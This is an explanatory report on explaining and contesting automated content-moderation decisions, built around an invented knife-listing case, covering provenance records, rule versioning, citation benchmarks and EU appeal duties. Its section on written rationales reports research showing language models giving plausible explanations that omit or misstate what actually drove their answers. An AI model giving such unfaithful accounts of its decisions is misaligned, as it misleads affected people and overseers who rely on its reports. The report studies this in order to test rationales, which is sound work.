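An operator can build the explanation from a record of what the software did instead of relying on the model's own account. Huynh and colleagues developed their loan system to do this in a three-month project with the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office.

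Each decision was recorded in PROV, a standard format for provenance, the history of how something came about. PROV has three basic elements: entities (such as an application or a credit score), activities (such as classifying a loan) and agents (people, organisations or software). Links between them show which activity used which entity and which agent was responsible. The elements and links form a graph that a program can follow from the decision back to the original data.

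One such graph covers the applicant with the 35.4% score. The application came from the applicant, the credit history from a credit agency, and the credit score from the company FICO. Software turned these into a set of features, which the model used to produce a recommendation to approve. Loan officer 112 then reviewed the recommendation along with the three original documents and rejected the application. The graph also lists the 2019 loan review policy as the officer's guide. The published diagrams do not show why the officer departed from the recommendation.

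To generate an explanation, a program extracts the relevant part of the graph with a query and inserts the results into a text template, which a language generator turns into sentences. If a customer asks whether the decision was fully automated, the query looks for human involvement, and the answer names the officer and the documents the officer used.

Workshops with experts from the regulator produced 13 categories of explanation, and the demonstrator supports eight of them. The team left out the three on fairness and bias because those terms had no agreed definition. The remaining two cover how the company makes choices such as setting the thresholds, and how often it rechecks the system. Both depend on records that people keep outside the software.

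In the invented knife case, the entities would include the listing and the rule text that the marketplace sent to the model. A query for the rule text would return version 6, because the software logged what it sent. The graph would be a better source than asking the language model which rule it had applied, since the model might output "the current weapons policy".

Huynh and colleagues point out that the graph shows which data went into the model, but not which data affected the result. They also leave open how to tell from a record whether a human reviewer's involvement was meaningful, and they did not test whether customers understood the explanations.

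Engineers have to plan these records in advance because a query can find only labelled information. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022), a later paper on the method, requires the record to contain enough detail for every specified explanation, arranged in patterns that the queries can find. Open Provenance's *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions*, the project's demonstration site, also has credit card and school scenarios.

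### What an auditor can learn from a record

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) compared a detailed decision record with an ordinary log from admission control in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An admission controller receives one proposed change, accepts or rejects it under a set of policies, and logs the result. Chernov's prototype receives a goal and several ways to meet it. It eliminates the options that break a policy, picks one of the rest, and records the whole process.

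Chernov took ten policies from a public library, each with one compliant and one non-compliant example, and gave the prototype both examples as options. He then asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone. The last column of the table below adds an invented equivalent for the knife case.

| Chernov's question | Decision record | Admission log | Invented equivalent for the knife listing |
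|---|---|---|---|
| Was the request admitted? | Yes | Yes | Did the listing stay up? |
| Which option served it? | Yes | No | Which sanction did the marketplace choose? |
| What else was considered? | Yes | No | Did it consider an age restriction? |
| Why was each rejected alternative rejected? | Yes | Yes | Why did it rule that out? |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No | Could the seller have kept the listing in another form? |
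| Can the decision be re-derived and checked? | Yes | No | Does the removal follow from the recorded steps? |

The decision record contained answers to all six questions, and the log contained answers to two. But Chernov wrote the questions, and three of them are about a choice between options, which an admission controller never makes. The result shows that a record of alternatives helps answer questions about alternatives. It is weaker evidence that auditors would do better work with such a record, and the sample of ten decisions is small.

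Chernov considers re-derivation the strongest of the six questions because it involves no judgement. The check compares the option the system chose with the highest-ranked option that, according to the record, passed the policies. The two matched in all ten cases. But the check doesn't test whether the recorded policy results are correct, so the invented removal would pass too.

Chernov's design calls for seven kinds of content, but the prototype's sample record has only three in full. The policy version appears in the text of the violation message instead of in a separate field, so the record of a decision without a violation might not include the version.

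An earlier stage of the same project is more directly relevant to the knife case. Chernov checked his policy engine against the library's published verdicts, and it at first matched 37 of 42. All five errors involved exemptions, which his rule format could not yet express properly. After he extended the format, the engine matched all 42. With the earlier format, a trace could have recorded every step accurately and still ended in the wrong outcome.

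### Why a written rationale may be unfaithful

A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision. A plausible explanation only has to sound right, and a language model can produce one without the other. The notation in *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, helps to show why. A reasoning model receives a prompt $q$, writes a chain of thought $c$, and then gives an answer $a$:

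$$c \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c)$$

The answer $a$ depends on the prompt $q$ as well as on the written reasoning $c$. A photo in a listing, or an association from training, can therefore affect the answer without appearing in $c$. If the operator requests an explanation $e$ only after the decision, the model produces $e \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, a)$. This explanation cannot have influenced the answer, which already existed.

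Experiments confirm that such gaps occur. The emotion recognition paper describes work by Turpin and colleagues in which biasing changes to the prompt shifted models' rationales, but the rationales never mentioned the bias. It also cites results from the RFEval benchmark showing that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful without reducing accuracy. An operator that measures only accuracy would miss this loss of faithfulness.

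Evidence from content moderation is thinner. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages on social issues and sorted the reasons they gave for refusing. The models cited length, content policy, misinformation and legal risk, but applied these reasons inconsistently to similar passages. The researchers did not take the reasons at face value, which seems right, although inconsistency alone does not prove that any particular reason was false.

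Many laboratory tests plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead looks for problems without planted cues, by changing prompts and observing what the model does. It cites cases in which models answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", so at least one line of reasoning had to be wrong. Its own experiments found reasoning that contained no false claims but omitted important parts of the decision. Such omissions may be the harder problem for enforcement, because an explanation like "The blade is 20 cm and the limit is 15 cm" could be true even if the model was reacting mostly to the photo.

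The instructions also affect the kind of reasons a model gives. *Policy Over Purpose*, a study of how models moderate reclaimed slurs, found that rationales became more superficial after the researchers steered the models through the prompt. None of these studies measures how often rationales are unfaithful in live enforcement, so they justify testing a rationale but not assuming it is false.

### Testing the explanation in the knife case

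The operator, or an auditor with access to the model, can test a rationale by rerunning the case with controlled changes. Whether the seller can demand such a test is a separate legal question. Suppose the model explained the removal in the invented example by citing the 15 cm limit in rule 4.2, version 6. The marketplace then runs seven variants of the prompt 20 times each, with the same model and settings. The results below are invented.

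| Variant | Removals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original listing and rules | 20 |
| Rules reformatted, same meaning | 19 |
| Blade length changed to 14 cm | 1 |
| Seller's town changed | 20 |
| Rule 4.2 deleted | 3 |
| An unrelated rule deleted | 20 |
| Version 7 in place of version 6 | 0 |

**Rerunning the case.** The model removed the listing in all 20 reruns of the original prompt, so the decision was probably not a fluke. The model might still leave the listing up occasionally, since even if it did so in 14% of runs on average, it would remove the listing 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. A mixed result would have been more informative, because it would mean that the seller lost the listing partly by chance.

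A fair rerun needs everything the model received, not only the rule and the listing. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* describes prompts as layered, with a model expected to follow moderation instructions only if they agree with the layers above them. A change to a hidden upper layer could therefore alter the result. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can also alter decisions about the same content. The reformatted variant, which measures this effect, changed one result in 20, so the marketplace should ignore differences of that size in the other rows.

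Rerunning does nothing to test the explanation. A model that removed the listing because of its photo would be just as consistent.

*Position* describes a test in which the tester changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies in both the original and the altered case. Here the reasoning implies that a listing for a 14 cm knife should stay up, and it did in 19 of 20 runs. Changing the seller's town should make no difference, and it made none. Both results support the claim that length mattered.

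The first result may still mislead, because a 14 cm blade suggests a smaller, more domestic knife, and the model's output might depend on that impression rather than on the limit. Testing blades of 14.9 cm and 15.1 cm would distinguish these explanations, since the two lengths give nearly the same impression but fall on opposite sides of the limit.

The test can also miss a real cause. If the length and the photo were each enough to trigger removal, changing either one alone would leave the outcome the same, and the tester might conclude that neither mattered. Nobody can try every fact, so a factor that the rationale omits and the tester never thinks of will stay hidden.

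**Removing the cited clause.** If rule 4.2 produced the removal, the listing should stay up once the rule is deleted. In the invented results, deleting rule 4.2 reduced removals from 20 to 3, while deleting an unrelated rule had no effect. Deleting the unrelated rule is a necessary control because shortening a prompt can change a model's answer regardless of which text is cut. The three remaining removals suggest that the model has some tendency to remove knife listings even without the rule, but a general clause on dangerous goods could also have caused them, and the tester would have to rule that out.

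This check matters because some models barely respond to the rules they receive. Llama Guard 3's standard prompt template lists 14 fixed safety categories and has no place for a custom policy. For *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), a paper on whether compliance verdicts depend on the rule supplied, the researchers bypassed the template and inserted their own rule as the only category. When Majumdar and colleagues tested a Llama Guard model on random Bluesky posts, it scored 0.14 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. A screen that showed a quoted clause beside such a model's verdict would give a false impression of how the model had decided.

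**Replacing the rule.** With the other checks alone, the marketplace would have a faithful explanation of a wrong decision. Only the check in the last row reveals the mistake, and someone would have to know about version 7 to think of running it. An operator can automate this check by rerunning recent removals whenever a rule changes, including any made after the new version took effect.

The invented result of zero removals is also optimistic. *Policy Over Purpose* tested a similar change on ShieldGemma, a safety model that scores content against a policy, by adding a statement that reclaimed slurs do not violate the hate speech policy. The changes in score were small compared with the model's decision threshold of 0.5, and smallest where the original policy already worked well. An exemption in the prompt may therefore leave many outcomes unchanged.

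*SingGuard* (2026) tries to correct this in training. It edits rules by adding exemptions or narrowing their scope, relabels each example under the edited text, and trains the model on the result. An operator could write tests the same way, using kitchen knives that should stay up under version 7 and hunting knives that should come down.

If version 7 had still led to 18 removals in the invented test, the marketplace would have two faults to fix. Updating the prompt would correct the rule on the seller's notice, but the model would keep removing kitchen knives. The marketplace would then need another model, or a coded exemption that runs before the listing reaches the model.

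## Showing which rule was applied and where it came from

A rule number goes out of date when someone renumbers, rewords or deletes the rule. Each Reddit community has its own rules, and its volunteer moderators often explain a removal in a public comment such as "Your comment violates Rule 2". In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a test for moderation models from about 9 million moderator comments. Reddit's programming interface supplies only the current rules, so the researchers could not look up what Rule 2 had meant on the day of a removal. Instead, they compared the wording of each comment with the community's current rules, and 672,493 comments matched closely enough to use. Many of the others may never have mentioned a rule. A user checking an old removal through the same interface would also be unable to look up the rule as it stood at the time.

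### What identifies a rule

A display avoids this problem if it identifies the rule in full, as the table does for the invented knife case. The table's wording and dates are also invented.

| Field | Rule the model applied | Rule in force on 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Weapons rule 4.2 | Weapons rule 4.2 |
| Exact text | "Blades over 15 cm are not allowed." | "Blades over 15 cm are not allowed, except on kitchen knives." |
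| Exceptions | None | Kitchen knives |
| Version | 6 | 7 |
| In force | 1 March to 30 September | From 1 October |
| Author and authority | Product safety team; approved by the head of policy | Product safety team; approved by the head of policy |
| Ground | The marketplace's own terms | The marketplace's own terms |

The version and the date are enough to expose the error. If version $v$ takes effect on date $s_v$ and its successor replaces it on date $e_v$, a decision on date $t$ may use version $v$ only if

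$$s_v \le t < e_v$$

For version 6, $e_v$ is 1 October and $t$ is 5 October, so the removal fails the check. The check can be run by a program that reads neither text, or by a person who knows nothing about knives or language models.

An outcome can be correct even if it fails the check. If version 7 had only corrected a spelling mistake, the listing would still have broken the rule. The screen should therefore show both versions of the rule side by side and mark the words that changed.

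The operator also has to choose which date $t$ refers to. Suppose the seller posted the knife in September, when version 6 was in force. The date of the decision makes more sense for deciding whether the listing may stay up, since the marketplace now allows the knife. The date of posting seems fairer for a penalty against the account, because otherwise the marketplace could punish a seller for something its rules allowed at the time. The display should show both dates and mark the one the operator used.

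A rule's author and authority matter because several people or systems can handle its text before it reaches a model. Majumdar and colleagues had to assemble the 177 rules in their version of Bluesky's policy from several places. The platform's Community Guidelines supplied 88. For the detailed rules on automated labels, the researchers gave the documentation of Hive, Bluesky's classifier supplier, to the language model Claude Sonnet and had it draft policy points. This is reasonable for an experiment, but if a platform did the same, its moderation model could accurately quote a sentence that nobody with authority over the rules had adopted.

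The ground tells the reader where to find the official text. According to an estimate by Kaushal and colleagues, which Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) cite in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, over 99.8% of the statements of reasons in the EU's public database rest on the company's own terms rather than on a law. (Ranucci and colleagues also treat this as the share of statements that use a catch-all category, but the ground and the category are separate fields.)

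When a rule comes from a company's terms, the reader needs a dated copy of them, preferably one the company cannot quietly change. The European Commission runs a database that keeps successive versions of the terms of very large platforms and search engines. Ranucci and colleagues retrieved 480 documents from it in July 2026. The database does not cover smaller services, so their users depend on whatever archive the company keeps.

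### When more than one rule applies

Many decisions involve several rules, and the display has to show how those rules relate to each other. *RuleSafe-VL* sorts the relations between rules into four types. The examples below adapt these types to the invented knife case.

- **Independent:** each rule applies regardless of the other. If the listing also lacked a required safety warning, the seller would need to see both breaches, because winning the argument about the blade would not restore the listing.
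- **Override:** one rule cancels the effect of another. The exemption in version 7 overrides the ban, so the screen should show both, along with the finding that this is a kitchen knife.
- **Gating:** one rule must be satisfied before another applies. If rule 4.2 covered only items "offered as weapons", the screen should state whether the system found that this one was, and on what evidence.
- **Threshold:** one rule changes the limit in another. If approved professional sellers could list blades up to 25 cm, the seller should see the limit for their own account as well as the general one.

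Sometimes two rules conflict and the rulebook does not specify which prevails. Lawyers often prefer the specific rule to the general one, or the later rule to the earlier one. An operator can adopt either convention, but the display should show which one the operator chose, since the affected person may want to challenge the choice between the rules rather than how either rule was interpreted.

Models cannot yet work out these relations reliably. In one *RuleSafe-VL* test, ten models were given a policy statement already split into small rules and had to label the relations between them. They were scored by macro-F1, which gives rare relation types the same weight as common ones. The best model, Gemini-3.1, scored 64.8 out of 100, while two human experts averaged 86.7 on a subset. On overrides alone, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 72.9.

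The safety model LLaVAGuard-7B had the highest score for recognising prohibited content, 83.7, but scored zero on overrides. A marketplace using such a model might reliably detect long blades but fail to handle the kitchen exemption. The test policies cover nudity, dangerous behaviour and injuries, so the exact figures may not apply to product listings.

Models also tend to miss some of the rules that a single item breaks. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 1,400 texts. Of the 980 that broke a rule, 81% broke more than one. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 0.79 with all violations pooled but 0.54 with each type weighted equally, because it found common violations such as insults far more reliably than rare ones. A notice that names one breach should therefore not imply that the system cleared the item under every other rule, since a seller could win an appeal and then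 lose the listing again under another rule.

The second part of the same benchmark is closer to the knife case. The researchers wrote rules for four settings, including a live esports chat and a shopping site's reviews, and allowed everything the rules did not forbid. Models had particular trouble when a rule changed from forbidding something to permitting it. Three language models produced most of the reference labels, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed, so some of the measured errors may come from mistakes in the labels.

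A decision can also rest on a broad principle, such as "be respectful", when a more precise rule exists. In an example from Kachwala and colleagues, a Reddit user in a community about Santa Monica, California, wrote that another user "must work for Dell" and insulted the man behind a hotel project. The community has a specific rule against calling people shills (secretly paid promoters) just because they disagree. The answer key listed that rule, but GPT-5.2 picked the general rule on respecting other users.

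The specific rule lets the commenter dispute whether the remark accused somebody of taking money, whereas the general rule leaves them to guess which words caused the removal. GPT-5.2's choice of the general rule is still defensible, since the comment was hardly respectful. When an operator does rely on a broad principle, the display should show this, quote the words that counted against the person, and give the reason no narrower rule applied. It can also link to earlier decisions under that principle so the person can argue that their case differs.

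### How often models name the right rule

A model can detect nearly every violation and still cite the wrong rule for most of them. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They tested Jev and Laya, which read ordinary language like a language model but return only a choice or a score, without written reasoning. One test, HateModerate, divides Facebook's hate speech policy into 41 specific policies. They ran it on 3,302 sentences, first with the written policies alone and then with five similar past decisions added for each sentence.

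| Model and material supplied | Violations flagged | Violations matched to the exact policy |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, written policies | 98.2% | 27.6% |
| Jev, written policies and past decisions | 96.5% | 54.3% |
| Laya, written policies | 100% | 10.4% |
| Laya, written policies and past decisions | 99.7% | 25.4% |

With the written policies alone, Jev named the right policy for only about 28% of the violations it flagged. The other notices would have correctly reported a violation but cited the wrong policy, so an appeal based on that citation would not have addressed the actual violation. Adding past decisions nearly doubled the share of correct citations, which suggests that a short written definition often leaves out what distinguishes a policy from similar ones. Laya's perfect detection rate means little because it flagged almost everything.

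Results on Reddit are similar. In the PluRule test, a model reads a comment and picks which community rule it breaks, if any. Half the comments are compliant, so a model that always answers "No rules broken" scores 50%. GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning and given the full discussion, scored 57.6%. It did best on rules about civility (69%) and self-promotion (63%), which most communities share, and worse on rules about relevance (44%) and low-effort comments (43%). Newer models may do better.

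Overall accuracy can hide poor rule selection. On the PluRule test, Jev scored 58.3% when Mazzoni and Failla gave it past decisions without the written rules, slightly more than GPT-5.2. But it identified the right rule for only 26.5% of the violating comments. Most of its score came from clearing 90% of the compliant ones. An operator choosing a model for a display that cites rules should ask for the share of violations matched to the exact rule and the share of compliant items wrongly flagged.

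A confidence score helps somewhat in identifying correct citations. With both written rules and past decisions, Jev gave 41% of its PluRule answers a confidence of at least 0.8, and 67.6% of those were correct, compared with 53.6% of all its answers. Because about a third of even these confident answers were wrong, the operator could show a reviewer the two or three most likely rules instead of one, so that the reviewer compares them before confirming a removal.

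Requiring an exact quotation makes a citation easier to check, because software can search the policy for the quoted words. Majumdar and colleagues required verbatim excerpts in their citation test, which covered 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled. The model gemma4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. Rules on copyright or ban evasion may not have applied to these posts, so the missing citations are not necessarily a fault.

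When they gave a post the same label, gemma4 and qwen3.5 cited the rules with similar frequency (a rank correlation of 0.82), but less so when their labels differed (0.58). The excerpts a model supplies after a decision may not reflect the actual reasons for it.

Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and judged which model's policy excerpts better supported its own decision. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some posts may have no single right rule, so a reviewer's screen should let the reviewer record a second applicable rule or a doubt about the first.

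### Errors in the reference answers

All these scores depend on which answers the test's makers treat as correct. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which systems apply written policies to cases such as tax returns and basketball transactions. None of them tests content moderation, but several of the faults they found could occur there too.

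In RuleArena Tax, the written instructions say to enter zero if a certain subtraction gives a negative result. The program that produced the reference answers left out this step. In one case, it calculated a refund of $387, but under the instructions the taxpayer owed $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Until then, the benchmark penalised models for following the rule in those cases.

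Scoring software distorted results more on the tax questions in LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests. The scorer deleted decimal points before reading an amount, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and rejected it. When the researchers corrected this on 96 cases, the share of answers accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, although the answers had not changed.

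Faults like these can also make a system look better than it is. In DeonticBench, a reference program counted one dependent twice and omitted the taxpayer's own exemption, but the two mistakes cancelled out and gave the right total of $4,000. A test that compares only final answers would mark a model as correct if it made the same two mistakes. Similarly, a moderation model could reach the right label under the wrong rule.

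In PolicyGuardBench, the researchers found 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels, so no system that gives one answer per input could match all the labels. In RuleArena's basketball section, the metric for cited rules could not detect some of the rules in the answer key, so it counted them as missed whatever the model wrote. An operator should therefore read some of the citations marked wrong before concluding that a model can't find the right clause.

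Xiao and Cai chose the nine benchmarks deliberately and checked parts of them only through selected cases, so their counts do not give an error rate for benchmarks in general. Three of PluRule's creators checked its labels directly by labelling 100 moderator comments by hand, and the benchmark's labels agreed with theirs in 96. Mistakes at that rate would lower a perfect model's score by only a few points, far less than GPT-5.2's shortfall.

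The compliant half of PluRule is less certain, because the researchers counted a comment as compliant if no moderator had replied to it, and moderators miss some violations. *Asking for It*, which presents another method for picking the applicable rule from a community's full list, notes that communities enforce their rules inconsistently. PluRule also accepts only one rule per violation, so these models may be somewhat better than their scores suggest.

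### From a category to a clause

Operators sometimes report a category instead of a rule. In the EU's public database, every statement of reasons must carry one of 17 categories. Fourteen name a kind of harmful or illegal content, such as violence, and three are catch-alls. The invented knife removal would fit "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products". It would also fit the catch-all for other breaches of a company's terms, whose subcategories include goods not permitted on the platform. Both categories would be accurate, but the seller could not identify rule 4.2 from either one.

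Ranucci and colleagues examined how well these categories match the rules companies write. They split 447 policy documents from 31 large services into passages and had GPT-4.1 assign categories to each. Of the 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) went to the catch-all for breaches of terms, more than to any other category.

That percentage is weak evidence. When one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only about 30% of the model's category labels matched, and only 12% did for the catch-all. Some figures also differ between the study's text and its table. For example, unsafe products make up 17.5% of the assignments for online marketplaces in the text and 20.5% in the table. The overlap between the official subcategories is better evidence because anyone can see it in the published list without relying on a model.

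The researchers propose a second required field for the kind of rule, such as commercial or procedural, because many terms have nothing to do with harmful content. This would help people who study the database as a whole. The clause and version would be more useful to someone checking a single decision.

Two earlier projects tried to identify the clause from the statement. Aspromonte and colleagues (2024) used language models to retrieve relevant sections of a platform's terms and explain statements using them. Eßer and Spanakis (2025) annotated 100 statements from TikTok and tested how well several models linked statements to the most relevant clause. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, report that such links can make enforcement easier to interpret. But according to Ranucci and colleagues, Eßer and Spanakis concluded that both the statements and the clauses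 were often broad.

Retrieval of this kind finds the clause that best fits the statement, which may not be the clause the operator applied. In the invented case, a search of the marketplace's current terms would return version 7, and the seller would not learn that the model had used version 6. An operator that keeps a full decision record can look up the clause and version it applied instead of guessing.

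### Publishing rules and the risk of evasion

Companies sometimes resist giving this much detail, arguing that exact rules help people evade them. If the marketplace publishes its 15 cm limit, a weapons seller can describe a 20 cm dagger as 15 cm long. If it publishes the kitchen exemption, the same seller can call the dagger a chef's knife. Publishing a score threshold might let someone edit an image until its score falls just below the threshold.

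Even when a rule is hidden, determined evaders can learn a good deal about it by trial and error. A seller with ten accounts can post ten descriptions and see which stay up, while an honest seller with one account loses income on the first mistake. Secrecy may slow evaders, but it also leaves honest sellers without grounds for an appeal. When evasion depends on a false statement, the marketplace can check the fact instead of hiding the rule, for example by asking for a photo of the blade beside a ruler.

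This reply is weaker for automated detection. Evaders lose time on each failed attempt, and a published threshold shows them exactly how far an image has to change, at least if they can obtain the score.

Bluesky publishes its code for turning Hive's scores into labels, as Majumdar and colleagues describe, despite the risk that people will use it to evade enforcement. A self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label, and a sexual activity score of at least 0.90 triggers the pornography label. The researchers point out that content scoring just below a fixed threshold can escape a label even when a person would find the violation obvious. That would also be true of a secret threshold. They did not measure whether anybody exploits the published thresholds, so Bluesky's example shows only that a platform can operate with public ones.

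There is some indirect evidence that withholding rules makes labels harder to interpret. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use for the labels rude, intolerance and threat, so Majumdar and colleagues had to rely on short definitions and phrases from a transparency report. When they labelled posts by hand, most of their disagreements concerned these three labels. They attribute this to the categories being subjective, which is plausible, but the missing rules may also have contributed. A user who wants to contest a "rude" label has even less information than the researchers had.

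Companies already disclose different parts of their systems. Meta's published policy includes 21,288 words of enforcement details, by the same researchers' count, so exact wording does not always need to be secret. Bluesky publishes its automated thresholds but withholds its instructions for moderators, although thresholds are the part an evader could use most precisely. Companies can also disclose details confidentially to a court or authority, as in the Austrian credit case.

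The invented marketplace could compromise by publishing every clause, limit and exemption with its version and dates, while showing the scan's search terms and score thresholds only to reviewers and auditors. The seller needs the limit and the exemption to contest the removal, but not the score at which the scan flags a listing. This compromise fails when a score alone decides the outcome, as with some of Bluesky's automated labels, because the threshold is then effectively part of the rule. An operator that keeps such a threshold secret should at least let the affected person request review by a human who applies the written definition without seeing the score.

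## Showing the status of an appeal and letting people contest

A seller who knows which clause led to a removal still needs a way to object and to learn what happens to the objection. In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to run their own complaint systems, and Article 21 lets users take disputes to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. These articles cover fewer companies than the duty to give reasons does, because they exempt most small companies and don't apply to hosting services that aren't platforms, such as web hosts.

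### What the status page shows

Article 20 requires platforms to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after being informed of a decision. The complaint system must be easy to use and must help users submit complaints that are "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The platform must handle complaints in a timely and non-arbitrary way, and reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must also send a reasoned answer that mentions the outside bodies. Qualified staff must supervise these answers, and the platform may not produce them solely by automated means.

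The table applies these duties to a status page for the invented knife case. The last row would matter only if the marketplace upheld the removal.

| Stage | What the Act requires | Invented status page |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | At least six months from the notice | You can appeal until 5 April. |
| Grounds accepted | No list of grounds | Wrong facts, wrong rule or version, an exemption, too severe a sanction, or another ground in your own words |
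| Evidence received | The system must help users substantiate a complaint | 6 October, 10:14: your explanation, a photo of the knife and a copy of version 7 |
| Reviewer | Qualified staff supervise; not solely automated | A moderator on the product safety team; the model that removed your listing takes no part |
| Expected time | "Timely", with no number of days | Most appeals of this kind take four days; yours is on day two. |
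| Sanction during the appeal | No rule | Your listing stays down until we decide. |
| Outcome and reasons | A reasoned decision without undue delay | Reversed: version 7 applied on 5 October and allows kitchen knives. |
| Next instance | The answer must mention outside bodies and other redress | You can go to any certified dispute body or to a court. |

The grounds listed on the form can decide the appeal. If the form offered only "wrong facts", the seller would probably choose that. A reviewer would then confirm that the blade is 20 cm long and uphold the removal without looking at the version.

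The form should also not demand too much proof at the start. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes the evidence needed to trigger a review from that needed to overturn a decision. Showing a serious possibility of error is enough for a review. A seller who writes "this is a kitchen knife" has done that, even without knowing about version 7. The marketplace has every version of its rules, so its reviewer can look up the rest.

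If the dashboard lists the evidence received, the seller can notice that a photo failed to upload while there is still time to resend it. The operator could also show whether the reviewer opened each file. An unopened file would be a good reason to ask for another review, although opening a file does not prove that the reviewer considered it.

The Act has no rule on suspending a sanction during an appeal, so the operator has to decide whether to do so. Leaving a dangerous item on sale can hurt buyers, while keeping a kitchen knife off sale costs the seller money that a later reversal doesn't return. If the invented seller normally sells two knives a day, they lose eight sales during a four-day review. The operator could wait to collect a fine until the appeal is decided. The page should clearly show whether the sanction applies during the appeal, since a seller who misunderstands this might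 list the knife again and receive a second penalty.

The outcome of an appeal has to address the person's objection. If a seller objects that a listing was removed under an old version of a rule, the reply "We checked your listing again and it violates rule 4.2" does not tell the seller whether anyone compared the two versions. A useful reply states the objection, what the reviewer checked and what they found. If the marketplace reverses the removal because the old version was used, it should also reopen the other removals under that version without waiting for those sellers to appeal.

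### Meta's appeal form

Facebook and Instagram's appeal process left out most of this. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users could already file an appeal, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* points out. The fault, The Brussels Times reports, was that they could not explain why they were appealing or provide supporting evidence. With such a form, the seller in the invented marketplace could have appealed but could not have mentioned version 7.

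Meta offered to change the form, and the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta will add a text box for the user's explanation and let users attach up to three files. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta has four months to make these changes, so the deadline is the end of March 2027.

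Meta avoided a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*. The finding against the company remained preliminary, so it isn't a ruling that Meta broke Article 20.

News coverage also highlighted a promise to replace 11 to 20 clicks with two. That promise concerns the tool for reporting illegal content in other people's posts, so the click counts don't measure how hard it was to appeal. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, blurred this distinction when she said, in a statement quoted by Fakti.bg, that people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to report illegal content or defend their freedom of expression.

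The text box and attachments fix a serious fault, because a reviewer can hardly assess an objection the user had no way to state. Three files would be plenty for the hypothetical knife seller, but might not be enough for someone who has lost an account over dozens of posts and needs to give the context of each.

The reported changes to appeals all concern what users can send. They do not include a deadline for the answer, a way to see the evidence received or information about who reviews the appeal. Meta could fulfil these commitments and users might still not know whether anyone had read their explanation.

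### Experiments with appeal forms

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with a baseline that offered none. None of the appeal designs improved how people perceived the fairness, accountability or trustworthiness of moderation decisions, or their feelings of control.

The result is weaker evidence against appeal forms than it seems. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) notes that the participants responded to hypothetical scenarios and that their written appeals could not change the outcome, which stayed unfavourable. The experiment therefore tested whether an appeal consoles people who lose anyway, not whether a better form helps people with good grounds win. A text box that led a reviewer to version 7 would be worth having even if sellers who lost their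 appeals felt no better.

In their appeals, participants contested the decision, but they also objected to automation, to the system's inconsistency and to the purpose of moderating content. A form with a fixed list of grounds has no place for these broader objections, and the reviewer of a single case could rarely act on them. The operator could add a box for comments on the rule and send these to the rule's owner, as long as the form makes clear that the comments go to a different person and won't decide the appeal.

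Many participants also did not know what to say or what would persuade a moderator. Vaccaro and colleagues proposed "scaffolding" the appeal, for example with a structured form that shows what information reviewers consider. For the invented knife listing, the form could ask what the item is for, how long the blade is and whether an exemption applies. The question about exemptions might prompt the seller to check the current rule.

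In a later project, *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) asked people to design the process themselves. They ran nine two-hour workshops with 33 participants from groups that moderation had harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. Each workshop started from a real case, such as the suspension of a painter who had shared a catalogue page showing one of her explicit works. The participants' ideas were about adding representation, improving communication and designing with compassion.

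Small groups made these proposals, and nobody tested whether they lead to better decisions. About a third of the participants had neither experienced content moderation nor heard about it from a friend. Still, the paper's opening example shows why changing the appeal form may not be enough. Facebook's systems suspended Native American users after flagging names such as Lone Hill or Brown Eyes as false. Many appealed individually, and Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the automated systems stayed the same until the community went to the press.

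Reviewers need protection from appeals too, because an appeal can take far less effort to send than to investigate. Reddit's volunteer moderators banned more than 4.9 million users from communities in 2021. Atreja and colleagues estimate that if 5% of them appealed, moderators would face roughly 250,000 appeals. They designed AppealMod with moderators to reduce this load. Banned users must answer further questions about their behaviour and the community's norms before moderators can see their appeal.

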